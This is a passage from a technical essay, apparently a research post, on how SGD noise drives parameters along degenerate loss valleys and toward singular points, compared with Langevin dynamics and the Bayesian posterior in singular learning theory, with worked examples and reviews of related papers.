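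In the noisy direction, the variance of 0.0045 is close to η/(2B) = 0.005. The variance in the nearly null direction is only a tenth of that. For small b, the Fisher information along (a, −b) is about a²b⁴/(2(a² + b²)), or 6 × 10⁻⁴ at the mean of the iterates. At that value, the linear model with c = h would approach its full variance over about 9,000 steps. The recorded run was more than thirty times as long, so its length does not explain the smaller variance.

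One possible reason is that the sample has only 200 points, so chance can make the curvature in this direction larger than the noise. The total predicted variance supports this, since it would be 0.01 if C and H were equal. The tutorial's maximum-likelihood estimate of a = 0.49 may also be inaccurate, because its gradient descent started at a = 0.5 and took 100,000 steps of size 0.001. In a direction with curvature 0.001, those steps cover only about 10% of the distance to the minimum.

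Another possible reason is that the curve on which ab is constant bends. In the linear model, the nearly null direction is a straight line, and only the loss pulls the parameters back along it. When the curve bends, noise in the sharp direction can also move the parameters systematically along the curve, which could shift the centre of the cloud and narrow its spread.

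## Movement along a curved valley: drift without diffusion

The linear model treats a nearly flat direction as a straight valley whose walls are equally steep along its whole length. Most valleys bend or have walls that get steeper along their length, and noise across the valley can then push the parameters along it. This push is systematic, so the parameters drift along the valley with very little random spread.

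### How noise across a valley pushes along it

Suppose that a model has two parameters, x and y, and predicts the number f = √a(x) · y, where a is a positive function. The targets are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so the excess loss is that of the earlier smooth valley, with curvature a(x) across it:

L = a(x)y²/2

The prediction is zero everywhere on the valley floor, y = 0, so x is a null direction there and receives no gradient noise.

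Let ē be the mean target in a minibatch of size B, which has variance 1/B. With a and its derivative a′ evaluated at the current x, one SGD step is

y ← (1 − ηa)y + η√a ē

x ← x − ½ηa′y² + ηa′yē/(2√a)

At each step, noise adds η²a/B to the variance of y, and the pull of the loss removes about 2ηa times the current variance. The two balance when the mean of y² is η/(2B). Steeper stretches have both more noise and a stronger pull, so this value is the same everywhere along the valley.

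In the update for x, the last term averages to zero because ē is independent of y. The middle term does not, because y² is never negative. On either side of the valley floor, the loss slopes down towards the flatter stretch. Replacing y² by its mean gives an average change of −(η²/4B)a′ per step, or, in the time unit t = ηk for k steps,

dx/dt = −(η/4B) a′(x)

For a = eˣ, multiplying out the two updates shows that each step lowers x − y²/4 by exactly ¼η²eˣ(f − ē)², so this quantity never increases and there is no random walk. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, the drift formula predicts that x moves from 0 to −1.25 in 10,000 steps, and the final x has a standard deviation of about 0.01 across separate runs. For Langevin dynamics at the matching temperature, the standard deviation would be 3.2, as in the linear model.

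Other models can have more random spread, with the variance growing by an amount proportional to η³ each step. This is the rate in Pashakhanloo's rule for noise at nearby points. The drift covers a fixed distance in about 1/η² steps. By then the variance is of order η, so it vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero.

The second premise of the argument is therefore too strong. Noise can move the parameters toward one part of a valley without spreading them over it, although that part need not be the one to which the posterior gives the most weight.

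The drift continues only while there is noise. If the targets contained no noise and the model fitted them exactly, y would settle at zero and x would stop moving. Shuffling the data into epochs should affect the drift less, because the fluctuations that drive x are in sharply curved directions, where Kühn and Rosenow found the same variance as with independent minibatches.

### The same valley under Langevin dynamics

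Langevin dynamics adds equally strong noise at every x, so the mean of y² is T/a, which is smaller where the valley is steeper. The average push on x is then −½a′ · T/a, or −(T/2)(log a)′. Noise also acts on x directly:

dx = −(T/2)(log a)′ dt + √(2T) dW

This is Langevin dynamics in x alone, with (T/2) log a in place of the loss, so its stationary density is proportional to a^(−1/2), like the posterior's.

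Both processes favour flat stretches, but SGD does so much more strongly. It moves to the lowest curvature it can reach by going downhill in a, and stays close to it. Langevin dynamics keeps moving along the whole valley, although it spends more time on the flatter stretches.

### The limit theorem for small learning rates

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version of this calculation. Their theorem has four main conditions:

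- The loss has three continuous derivatives.
- The minimizers form a smooth manifold Γ, a curve or surface without corners or crossings.
- At every point of Γ, the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction across Γ.
- Gradient flow, the continuous limit of gradient descent, carries every nearby point to Γ, and the limiting process never leaves this neighbourhood.

By the theorem, the SGD parameters after t/η² steps converge in distribution to a random process on Γ as η goes to zero. Any gradient noise along Γ remains in the limit as random motion. Noise across Γ contributes only a drift, which is its average second-order effect.

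To separate the drift along the valley from the fast pull towards it, Li, Wang and Arora follow Φ(w), the point where gradient flow from the current parameters w would end. Moving along the gradient does not change Φ, so the fast pull drops out of the equation. On the valley Γ, the first derivative of Φ keeps only the part of a step that lies along the valley, which removes noise across it. The second derivative is generally not zero for noise across the valley, and it produces the drift.

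If the noise covariance is c times the Hessian H on Γ, the limit has no random part:

dY/dt = −(c/4) ∇_Γ tr(H)

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along Γ and tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures. This case covers squared error with fresh label noise at every step. Setting c = 1/B recovers the drift in the two-parameter valley.

If the noise is isotropic, the limit is Brownian motion on Γ plus a drift that lowers the log-determinant of the Hessian across the valley, which is the logarithm of the product of the positive curvatures. The paper prints a coefficient of ½ for the drift, but its general formula gives ¼. Only ¼ agrees with the stationary density a^(−1/2), since ½ would give 1/a.

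### Trace against determinant

The trace and the determinant are equal when there is only one direction across the valley, but with two directions they can be smallest at different places. For example, suppose x runs from −3 to 3 and the curvatures across the valley are e^(2x) and e^(−x).

The trace is e^(2x) + e^(−x). Its derivative is zero where 2e^(2x) = e^(−x), so SGD with label noise settles at x = −(log 2)/3, which is about −0.23. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, a run that starts at x = 1 reaches this point within a few thousand steps and then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.015.

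The determinant is eˣ, so the Langevin density is proportional to e^(−x/2). It has a mean of −1.31 and peaks at x = −3, where it is about four times as high as at x = −0.23, even though the trace is 20.1 at x = −3 and only 1.9 at x = −0.23. SGD moves away from x = −3 because one of the curvatures there is large, but the posterior density is highest there because the other curvature is so small that the near-optimal region is wide overall.

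Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derived the trace rule under similar assumptions and extended it to other kinds of noise. For a function q of the curvatures hᵢ across the valley, they show that noise with variance hᵢ ∂q/∂hᵢ in each direction lowers q on average. This noise is proportional to curvature if q is the sum of the curvatures, and equally strong in every direction across the valley if q is the logarithm of their product, the determinant. Gradient descent with isotropic noise only across the valley therefore drifts towards a smaller determinant without diffusing along it.

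The same theorem covers noise proportional to h^γ, the power law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to trained networks. Such noise lowers the sum of h^γ. In the example, the resting point becomes −(log 2)/(3γ), which is −0.15 at γ = 1.5 and −2.31 at γ = 0.1. So SGD would lower the trace itself only if its noise were exactly proportional to curvature. The superlinear noise measured under cross-entropy would push SGD away from large curvatures even more strongly, moving it further from regions of higher posterior density.

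Wei and Schwab tested the difference in a toy model where the trace and the determinant tend to move in opposite directions. SGD-shaped noise lowered the trace, and isotropic noise lowered the determinant. They also trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. From each of thousands of points along each run, they ran full-batch gradient descent to a nearby solution with a training loss of about 0.005. After the first few epochs, the straight lines between successive solutions also had low loss, and the estimated trace fell along the path on average.

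In another experiment, SGD started from a poor solution, obtained by including examples with shuffled labels in the training data. Training on only the clean examples then moved SGD along a connected set of low-loss solutions, lowering both the trace and the validation loss. In the CIFAR-10 runs, however, the trace kept falling slightly while the validation loss rose, so a lower trace does not guarantee better predictions.

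### Label noise against Gaussian noise

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two kinds of noise can lead to very different solutions. The model has d inputs xⱼ and outputs Σⱼ vⱼ²xⱼ, and it is trained on far fewer than d examples. Only r of the true coefficients are non-zero. Many parameter vectors fit the data exactly, and most of them use inputs unrelated to the target.

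They begin with a one-dimensional random walk that multiplies v by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability at each step. The mean of v never changes, but one step up and one step down together multiply v by 1 − η², so a typical path shrinks toward zero. If v starts at 1 and η = 0.1, its typical value after 10,000 steps is about 10⁻²². Ordinary Brownian motion does not shrink in this way, because its steps do not get smaller near zero.

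In the full model, label noise shrinks the coefficients in a similar way, but fitting the data keeps the ones that matter from shrinking to zero. HaoChen and colleagues prove that SGD with strong label noise and a three-stage learning-rate schedule recovers the true parameters with probability at least 0.9, even from large starting values. The number of examples needs to grow only as r², up to logarithmic factors. Li, Wang and Arora later used their limit theorem to reduce this to r log d for a closely related model, with a constant learning rate. Gradient descent from a large starting point needs a number of examples proportional to d.

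For Langevin dynamics, HaoChen and colleagues prove that exp(−L/T) has an infinite integral at every temperature if the true parameters are all zero and the number of examples, n, is at most d/3. We can see why by changing variables to uⱼ = vⱼ². This contributes a factor of about R^(−d/2) at a large distance R from the origin, because the valley is narrower there. But the set of exact fits has d − n dimensions, so the amount of it at distance R grows as R^(d−n−1). The product is R^(d/2−n−1). Although the flattest solution is at zero, there are so many slightly steeper ones that the integral of this product diverges whenever n is at most d/2.

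This result shows that the volume of a valley can favour its far end while noise-driven drift leads to its flattest point. It does not show that Bayesian learning fails on this problem, because a Gaussian prior would make the integral finite.

HaoChen and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding Gaussian noise of the best-tuned size improved the validation error by about 2%, while adding label noise improved it by about 15%, enough to match small-batch training. They chose label noise for their theory partly because minibatch noise vanishes once the model fits every example exactly.

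### Drift along symmetry directions

Symmetries of a network create valleys of their own, and there the drift follows a simple rule. Take the earlier model f = xy, written here as f = uv, with a target of mean 1 and label noise of variance 1. If g is the minibatch average of the prediction minus the target, one SGD step gives

u² − v² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

The first-order terms in η cancel exactly. Since g² averages about 1/B, each step multiplies the difference between u² and v² by about 1 − η²/B. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, less than 1% of the difference remains after 5,000 steps. A run that starts at (2, ½) ends near (1, 1), the flattest point of its valley.

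Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, generalise this to symmetries that move the parameter vector θ in the direction Aθ, for a symmetric matrix A. Gradient flow then conserves Q = ½θᵀAθ. In a continuous-time approximation of SGD without weight decay, noise with covariance C changes Q on average at the rate

dQ/dt = (η/2B) tr(CA)

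They call this motion a Noether flow, after the theorem in physics that links symmetries to conserved quantities.

They also prove that, unless dQ/dt is zero throughout, each set of parameters related by such a symmetry has exactly one resting point, which may lie at infinity, and that the drift leads towards it. For example, when f = uv and u is much larger than v, v receives most of the noise because the gradient with respect to v is proportional to u. This noise increases the average of v², which lowers u² − v². When v is larger, the noise raises u² − v² instead, so the parameters are at rest only when the noise in the two factors balances.

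For the weights w into a batch-normalised unit, A is the identity matrix. Every minibatch gradient is perpendicular to w, so each step increases the squared length of w by η²|ĝ|². Without weight decay, the length has no finite resting point.

The sum of the softmax biases does not drift, because it is linear in the parameters and therefore has no second-order term for the noise to act on.

The solution where the noise balances is not always the flattest. In experiments with a two-layer linear network, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD ended at a sharper solution for some data distributions and a flatter one for others. The trace rule holds only when the noise is proportional to the Hessian, and even when the trace falls, the curvature in the sharpest direction can rise.

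### Can noise in other directions leak into the valley?

The proof that null directions receive no noise applies to each point separately. It does not by itself rule out that a sequence of noisy moves in other directions could add up to random motion along the valley, which would support the Langevin picture.

This can happen. Consider a model with three parameters and two outputs:

f₁ = y, f₂ = z + xy

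Both targets are noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Both outputs are zero everywhere on the x-axis, so the axis is a valley, and x is a null direction at every point on it. The gradients of the outputs, in the order (x, y, z), are (0, 1, 0) and (y, x, 1). Suppose we start at the origin and take a small step of size s along the first gradient, then one along the second, then a step back along the first and a step back along the second. During the second step y equals s, so x rises by s². The third step returns y to almost zero, so the fourth barely changes x. The four steps therefore move the point by s² along x, although neither gradient had an x-component at the origin.

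The bracket of two vector fields V₁ and V₂ measures this displacement:

[V₁, V₂] = (DV₂)V₁ − (DV₁)V₂

where DV is the matrix of derivatives of V. For the two gradients above, the bracket is (1, 0, 0), which points along the valley. Hörmander's condition is that the noise directions, together with all their repeated brackets with each other and with the drift, span the whole space. When it holds, the random process has a smooth density, even if the noise at each point covers only a few directions.

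For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the condition discussed in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) requires that no eigenvector of the Hessian H lie in the null space of the noise covariance C. A valley with no noise along it fails this condition because its direction v satisfies both Hv = 0 and Cv = 0. Noise can therefore reach this direction only through changes in the gradients that the quadratic approximation leaves out.

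In the three-parameter model, SGD adds random spread along x near the origin with variance η³/(4B²) per step. Langevin noise of the same strength would add η²/B. The SGD variance is therefore η/(4B) times the Langevin variance, or 1/400 of it for η = 0.1 and B = 10.

The drift is larger. The trace of the Hessian on the valley is 2 + x², so SGD moves towards x = 0 at an average rate of η²x/(2B) per step. Drift and leak together give x a stationary variance of η/(4B), which is 0.0025 at these settings. The determinant of the Hessian across the valley is 1 at every x, so Langevin dynamics would spread the parameters evenly over any bounded stretch of it. The bracket condition lets SGD diffuse a little, but SGD still concentrates near x = 0, even though the posterior is uniform along the valley.

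### Symmetries that block the leak

In the model f = uv, brackets cannot turn noise into motion along the valley. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses this model as its first example of a conservation law, a function of the parameters that gradient flow keeps constant for any training data. The conserved function here is u² − v². Every per-example gradient is a multiple of (v, u), and moving along (v, u) leaves u² − v² unchanged, so any sequence of such moves, forwards or backwards, does too. Each point on a branch of the valley uv = 1 has a different value of u² − v², so these moves cannot lead from one point on the branch to another.

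Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove the general result that a function is conserved for all datasets exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to all possible per-example gradients and their repeated Lie brackets. If these vectors span k of the D dimensions near a point, there are D − k independent conservation laws there, each of which rules out one direction of leakage.

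SGD only approximates gradient flow, and the same paper bounds the resulting error in a conserved quantity by a multiple of the squared step size. In the model f = uv, the factor 1 − η²g² differs from 1 by an error of this size. This error also causes the drift, so a symmetry can prevent diffusion but still let the parameters drift.

Symmetries prevent diffusion along only some of the null directions in a large network. A two-layer network of rectified linear units has one rescaling symmetry for each hidden unit, but it can have many more null directions than hidden units when there are more parameters than examples. Whether noise causes diffusion along the remaining null directions depends on the brackets of the gradients for the data. Changing the optimizer can also remove the protection that symmetries provide. For a simplified version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient,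 the 2025 paper found no conservation laws in two-layer linear networks, except when every layer has width one.

### What the proofs of fast mixing assume

Some theorems do show that SGD spreads over a set of minimizers and forgets where it started. In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu study losses that do not change when all the weights are scaled by the same factor. They prove that, with weight decay of strength κ, SGD approaches a limiting process within 1/(ηκ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Over longer times, this process converges to the same distribution of weight directions from every starting point near the minimizers.

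The convergence depends on an assumption called controllability. At each minimizer, the per-example gradients must have components in every direction along the set of minimizers with the same length. In a valley of equally good points along null directions, all of these components are zero, so the assumption fails.

Li, Wang and Yu's simplest experiment has a circle of minimizers, and they add Gaussian noise to the gradient by hand, including along the circle. They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, whose weight norm and training accuracy levelled off within about 100 epochs. But the final test accuracy was higher when they lowered the learning rate and continued training from later points in the run. This shows slow movement among solutions with similar training accuracy. A drift towards flatter solutions would produce the same improvement, so the experiment is not evidence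 of diffusion in particular.

Barbieri and colleagues prove that SGD's continuous approximation has at least one stationary distribution under growth and smoothness conditions. For general losses, they prove convergence to a unique distribution only after adding Gaussian noise to every step, which makes the noise non-degenerate. They also solve an example in which some directions have curvature but no noise. The distribution collapses to a single value in those directions and settles into a Gaussian in the noisy ones.

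### Entropic confinement between connected solutions

A drift towards flatter regions could explain why trained networks rarely wander between solutions that low-loss paths connect. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) tested this idea on wide residual networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They connected the resulting solutions with AutoNEB, an algorithm that represents a path as a chain of points joined by springs and lowers the loss by moving the points at right angles to the chain.

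The loss inside these paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose steeply away from the ends, whether measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or by an estimate of its trace. Near one path, the whole measured spectrum shifted upwards.

They then placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD, projecting the parameters back onto the path after every 15 steps. Projecting after every step would have removed the drift, because the fluctuations across the path need time to build up. The networks moved back to the nearer end, even where the loss increased on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, even after correcting for the larger steps. The drift formula predicts both effects, since it gives a rate per unit of ηk proportional to η/B. Adam and SGD with momentum returned faster still.

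Di Carlo and colleagues explain the result with a Langevin model like the one above. They give the effective potential for a valley of curvature g(y) as T log g, but their derivation omits a factor of ½, and the correct value is (T/2) log g. Many small increases in curvature can still add up to a high barrier. If the curvature rises by 10% in each of 1,000 directions, the Langevin density falls by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰.

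The experiment does not show that SGD's force has this entropic form. With SGD-shaped noise, the push depends on the slope of the trace, not that of the log determinant. The two slopes have the same sign on these paths because all the curvatures rise together. Telling them apart would require a path on which some curvatures rise while others fall.

Di Carlo and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on the same sequence of data up to some epoch and on different sequences afterwards. When the split came early, the loss changed proportionally more than the curvature along the straight line between the final networks. When it came late, the loss barrier had largely disappeared, but the curvature was still higher between the two networks than at either one. They found the same pattern with a deeper residual network on CIFAR-100.

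It is less certain that these barriers confine ordinary SGD. Without the projection, the networks left the path. There are many low-loss paths between any two solutions, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that AutoNEB paths and straight lines may not represent them. If there is a flatter route that neither method finds, the parameters could drift around the barrier.

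## Points where valleys meet or flatten further

The drift results for smooth valleys assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction across the valley. This assumption fails where two valleys cross, because a direction across one valley runs along the flat floor of the other. It also fails along a valley whose cross-section is flatter than a parabola at the bottom. According to singular learning theory, the posterior puts the most weight on these points, because they have the smallest λ, or the largest m among points with equal λ. SGD can concentrate at points with small λ, as the posterior does, only if it can reach them.

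### Langevin dynamics near a crossing

Larsson studies isotropic Langevin dynamics as the temperature T goes to zero, for any non-negative real-analytic loss, starting from a point where the loss is zero. To keep the noise from vanishing in this limit, Larsson measures time in units that fix its strength:

dX = −(1/T) ∇L(X) dt + √2 dB

where B is Brownian motion. For a run with step size η, one unit of this time is 1/(ηT) steps, or 2,000 steps at η = 0.1 and T = 0.005. As T shrinks, the gradient holds the process ever closer to the zero-loss set, but leaves it free to move along that set.

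Take the loss x^(2p) y^(2q), where p and q are positive integers. Its zero set consists of the two axes. Suppose the process starts on the x-axis, away from the origin. Then y fluctuates quickly around zero, and the average of L/T settles at 1/(2q), however steep the loss is at the current x. The force on x is −(2p/x)(L/T), so its average is −(p/q)/x, and x follows

dX = −(p/q)(1/X) dt + √2 dB

As on a smooth valley, the drift is the slope of the logarithm of the near-optimal strip's width. Here that width is proportional to |x|^(−p/q), so the pull towards the origin grows without limit as x approaches zero. If p is at least q, the integral of the width diverges at the origin, and the process reaches the origin in finite time and never returns to the x-axis. If p is smaller than q, the integral is finite, and the process reaches the origin but leaves again.

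The model f = xy has p = q = 1, so on either axis

dX = −(1/X) dt + √2 dB

and the process stops at the origin. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives d(X²) = 2√2 X dB, which has no drift term. The average of X² over many runs therefore never changes, although every run eventually stops at zero. The probability of having stopped by time t is exp(−x₀²/4t). From x₀ = 2, this is 37% at t = 1 and 90% at t = 10, and by then the remaining runs are far enough out to keep the average at 4.

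For f = x²y, p = 2 and q = 1. On the x-axis the drift is −2/X, and the process starting at x₀ takes x₀²/2 units of time on average to reach the origin. It then moves onto the y-axis, where the drift is only −1/(2Y) because the exponents swap roles. It keeps moving along that axis, with a density proportional to |y|^(−1/2), and occasionally passes through the origin.

At any positive temperature, Langevin dynamics can leave a crossing. It also spends much of its time elsewhere, because the near-optimal volume concentrates at the crossing only slowly as the temperature falls.

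### From two axes to a general zero set

Larsson divides the zero set into strata, grouping points that have the same pair (λ, m). A stratum is deeper if its λ is smaller, or if its m is larger at the same λ. For x²y², the crossing is deeper than the rest of the axes. For x⁴y², the whole y-axis is deeper than the rest of the x-axis.

The proof uses the Dirichlet form, an integral that determines the process. For test functions φ and ψ it is

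∫ ∇φ · ∇ψ exp(−L/T) dw

Larsson proves that the Dirichlet form with weight exp(−L/T), multiplied by T^(−λ) (log 1/T)^(1−m), converges as T goes to zero to an integral over the stratum (λ, m) alone, with a fixed weight. The result applies to test functions that vanish near deeper strata and whose gradients are tangent to the stratum. The limit is also a Dirichlet form, so it defines a random process with continuous paths on the stratum. Inside the region under study, these paths can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one. This suggests that Langevin dynamics moves through increasingly singular strata and ends in the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero set.

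Larsson does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to these limiting processes, or that the processes on separate strata join into a single process. In the examples, infinite weight near the deeper stratum traps the process, but Larsson does not prove that the weight is infinite near every deeper stratum. The theorem requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

Another gap is that Larsson's loss is the training loss on a fixed sample, whereas singular learning theory takes λ from the expected loss. Suppose we fit f = xy to a million targets that are pure noise with variance 1. Their sample mean will typically be about 0.001 from zero. If it is 0.001, the training loss is lowest on the hyperbola xy = 0.001, which is smooth and passes within 0.045 of the origin, so the crossing disappears. However, at the posterior's temperature of 10⁻⁶, the process fluctuates by a few hundredths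 near the origin, which makes the difference hard to see.

The most important gap for SGD is that the method does not cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, a case Larsson singles out as particularly interesting. The Dirichlet form describes processes that look the same forwards and backwards in time at equilibrium, and such noise generally breaks that symmetry.

If the zero set has disconnected parts, Langevin dynamics has to cross a region of higher loss to get from one to another. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes when the lowest route runs through a single ordinary saddle. With d parameters and a barrier of height h, the mean time to leave a component is proportional to

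T^(λ − d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) exp(h/T)

At T = 10⁻⁶, leaving a component with λ = 1/4 takes about 32 times as long as leaving one with λ = 1/2 over the same barrier, ignoring constants. This equals the ratio of their posterior weights at a million examples. Wang and Zhu also assume isotropic noise, and say that extending the analysis to SGD would require handling noise that depends on the parameters.

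### SGD at the crossing of f = xy

Now train f = xy with SGD on targets with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the minibatch average of the prediction minus the target. One step subtracts ηry from x and ηrx from y, so

x + y → (1 − ηr)(x + y)

x − y → (1 + ηr)(x − y)

Multiplying the two lines shows that each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²r², as in the smooth valley. Suppose SGD starts at (2, 0), with η = 0.1 and B = 1. Label noise alone makes the average of r² equal to 1, so x² − y² falls from 4 to about 0.03 in 500 steps. Fluctuations in xy make it fall slightly faster. The final value varies by roughly a third between runs, but x² − y² shrinks in every run. At the matching temperature of 0.05, these 500 steps correspond to 2.5 units of Larsson's time. By then 67% of the limiting Langevin runs would have reached the origin, but the average of x² would still be 4.

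A small value of x² − y² means only that |x| and |y| are almost equal. Both then go to zero because multiplying a number by a random factor of 1 + ηr or 1 − ηr reduces its logarithm on average, which is also why HaoChen and colleagues' random walk shrinks. Close to the origin, log|x + y| and log|x − y| each fall by about η²/(2B) per step. SGD therefore converges to the origin, the most degenerate point of the zero set, even though the noise at every point on an axis has no component along that axis.

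Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the same decay of the difference Q between the squared weights in a two-weight model whose best-fitting product is 1. When they replaced SGD with gradient descent plus isotropic Gaussian noise, Q spread without limit. They describe the distribution exp(−L/T) as uniform in Q. A change of variables instead gives a density proportional to 1/√(Q² + 4) at low temperature, which still has an infinite integral. If the best-fitting product is 0, the density is proportional to 1/|Q|, and its integral also diverges at Q = 0. This second divergence is the infinite weight that traps Langevin dynamics at the crossing.

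SGD's motion towards the crossing depends on label noise. If every target is exactly 0, then r = xy is zero on both axes, so SGD never moves from a point on either of them. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) prove a related result for smooth sets of exact fits in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*. In the limit of small learning rates η, SGD with the version of minibatch noise they study does not move along such a set within order 1/η steps, or even within order 1/η² steps, which is the time scale of the drift under label noise.

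### Convergence to a singular point that is not a minimum

SGD can converge to the origin even if other parameters fit better. Suppose the targets have a small positive mean μ. The best fits then lie on the hyperbola xy = μ, and the origin is a saddle, because the loss falls along the line x = y. Near the origin the prediction is negligible, so each step multiplies x + y by 1 + ηt, where t is the average target in the minibatch. On average, log|x + y| changes per step by about

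ημ − η²(μ² + 1/B)/2

The positive term comes from the slope of the loss and pushes SGD away from the origin, while the negative term comes mainly from the noise and pulls it back. At η = 0.1 and B = 1, the negative term is larger when μ is below about 0.05.

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a Type-II saddle as one where the gradient noise vanishes in the escape directions. For linearised dynamics along a single direction, the paper proves that SGD converges to the saddle in probability if and only if the average logarithm of the random factor is negative. In an experiment with a ReLU network, SGD began to leave ordinary saddles at once but took much longer to start leaving Type-II saddles. Ziyin, Li and Ueda obtain the same threshold for the two-weight model from its stationary distribution. When η/B exceeds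 a critical value, both weights are zero with probability one.

This attraction to a singular point differs from the posterior's preference for volume. At μ = 0.04, the excess loss at the origin is 0.0008, which lowers the posterior density there by a factor of e⁸⁰⁰ with a million examples. SGD still converges to the origin because the threshold for doing so depends on η, B and the noise in the targets, not on the number of examples.

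The usual learning coefficient does not apply at such a saddle, because nearby parameters have lower loss. Finding a suitable replacement for the saddles that deep linear networks pass during training is on Levine's list of open problems. The noise also disappears at the singular point in those networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives a diffusion coefficient for each mode. When the mode's strength s is near zero, this coefficient is proportional to s^(4(D−1)/D), where D is the number of layers. It is zero at s = 0 even with label noise, and it vanishes faster in deeper networks.

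### Approaching and freezing: f = x²y

With the same noisy targets, one SGD step for f = x²y is

x → (1 − 2ηry) x

y → y − ηrx²

On the x-axis, the noise moves y up and down, and the curvature across the axis is x⁴. The drift formula for smooth valleys then gives, after k steps,

1/x² = 1/x₀² + 2η²k/B

With η = 0.1 and B = 10, x falls from 1 to 0.58 in 1,000 steps and to about 0.22 in 10,000. At the matching temperature, Larsson's limiting process would take 1,000 steps on average to reach the origin from x = 1, whereas SGD approaches the origin without reaching it. The formula is reliable while x² is well above η/B. Below that, the loss pulls y back so weakly that y cannot reach its usual spread before x changes, and the formula gives only the order of magnitude.

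Langevin dynamics continues from the origin along the y-axis, but SGD cannot. Each SGD step multiplies x² − 2y² by exactly 1 − 2η²r²x². If the steps are small enough to keep this factor positive, the sign of x² − 2y² never changes. A run that starts on the x-axis therefore keeps |y| below |x|/√2, so it can approach the y-axis only at the origin. The local learning coefficient λ is 1/2 on the x-axis away from the origin and 1/4 at the origin, so SGD still moves towards a smaller λ, as the posterior would favour.

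On the y-axis, x is zero, so the gradient of f, (2xy, x²), is also zero. Every per-example gradient is then zero whatever the target, and SGD does not move. Huang and Deng note that label noise generally keeps SGD from stopping on a set of exact fits, because changed labels produce new gradients. The y-axis is an exception, since no label can produce a gradient there. By contrast, over 10,000 steps at η = 0.1 and T = 0.005, the limiting Langevin process would raise the average of y² by 5.

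If SGD starts slightly off the axis, it typically moves back toward it. The logarithm of |x| falls by about 2η²y²/B per step on average, so at y = 1, with η = 0.1 and B = 10, x typically shrinks to about 10⁻⁹ of its starting value in 10,000 steps. If x starts at 0.01, y hardly changes in that time. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) defines an invariant set as a set of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it is there, and gives a sufficient condition for gradient noise to attract SGD to such a set. The invariant sets it studies correspond to simpler subnetworks, which are sparse or have low-rank weights.

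### Simulations on four degenerate losses

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares SGD with the posterior in small models of the form f = Q(w)z, where Q is a polynomial and z is a standard normal input. The target is unrelated noise, so the excess loss is proportional to Q². The post's formula for λ omits a factor of ½, so the table gives corrected values. The constant c is positive.

| Loss | Less degenerate minima | More degenerate minimum | Result of SGD |
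|---|---|---|---|
| (w + c)²(w − c)⁴ | w = −c, λ = 1/2 | w = c, λ = 1/4 | Almost all runs moved to w = c |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/2 | origin, λ = 1/3 | Runs moved slowly towards the origin |
| (w − c)⁶(w + c)⁴ | w = −c, λ = 1/4 | w = c, λ = 1/6 | Runs that began near w = −c stayed there |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/4, m = 1 | origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | Runs stayed where they were on the line |

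In the top row, SGD had to cross a barrier. The simulation used 10,000 runs of 500 steps, with c = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20, and the fraction of runs left near w = −c fell exponentially. The large step size probably explains this, although it also agrees with the posterior's preference for w = c. With the loss as the post defines it, the curvature at w = −c is about 168, so η times the curvature is 1.7, close to the value of 2 at which full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable. The post reports that escape required a learning rate above about 0.007 and a sharp enough minimum, while the batch size had much less effect. If noise carried SGD over the barrier as in Langevin dynamics, the batch size would have a strong effect, because the escape time depends exponentially on 1/T and T is proportional to 1/B.

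For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², there is no barrier between the line and the origin. In the post's experiment, 1,000 runs started on the line and zigzagged towards the origin, slowing as they approached. The curvature across the line is proportional to w₂⁴, as on the x-axis for f = x²y, so the distance to the origin should also shrink like 1/√k. After 5,000 steps the runs did not match the posterior, though the post conjectures that both would eventually concentrate entirely at the origin.

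This simulation also contradicts the post's main inference about the Hessian's degenerate directions, that "SGD cannot move along those directions". SGD moved along w₂, although that direction is degenerate at every point of the line. Noise across the line moved the parameters to points where the next gradient had a component along the line, as in the smooth valleys. Zero noise along a direction therefore permanently prevents SGD from moving along it only if every per-example gradient is zero at the current point, or if the direction stays null throughout training, as in the softmax example.

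In the two cases where SGD got stuck, every gradient vanished at the minima, and momentum did not help. For (w − c)⁶(w + c)⁴, more runs still ended at the more degenerate minimum because its wider basin contained more of the starting points. The posterior's preference between these minima is also weak at ordinary sample sizes. Ignoring constants, the odds grow as n^(1/12), which is only about 3 at a million examples.

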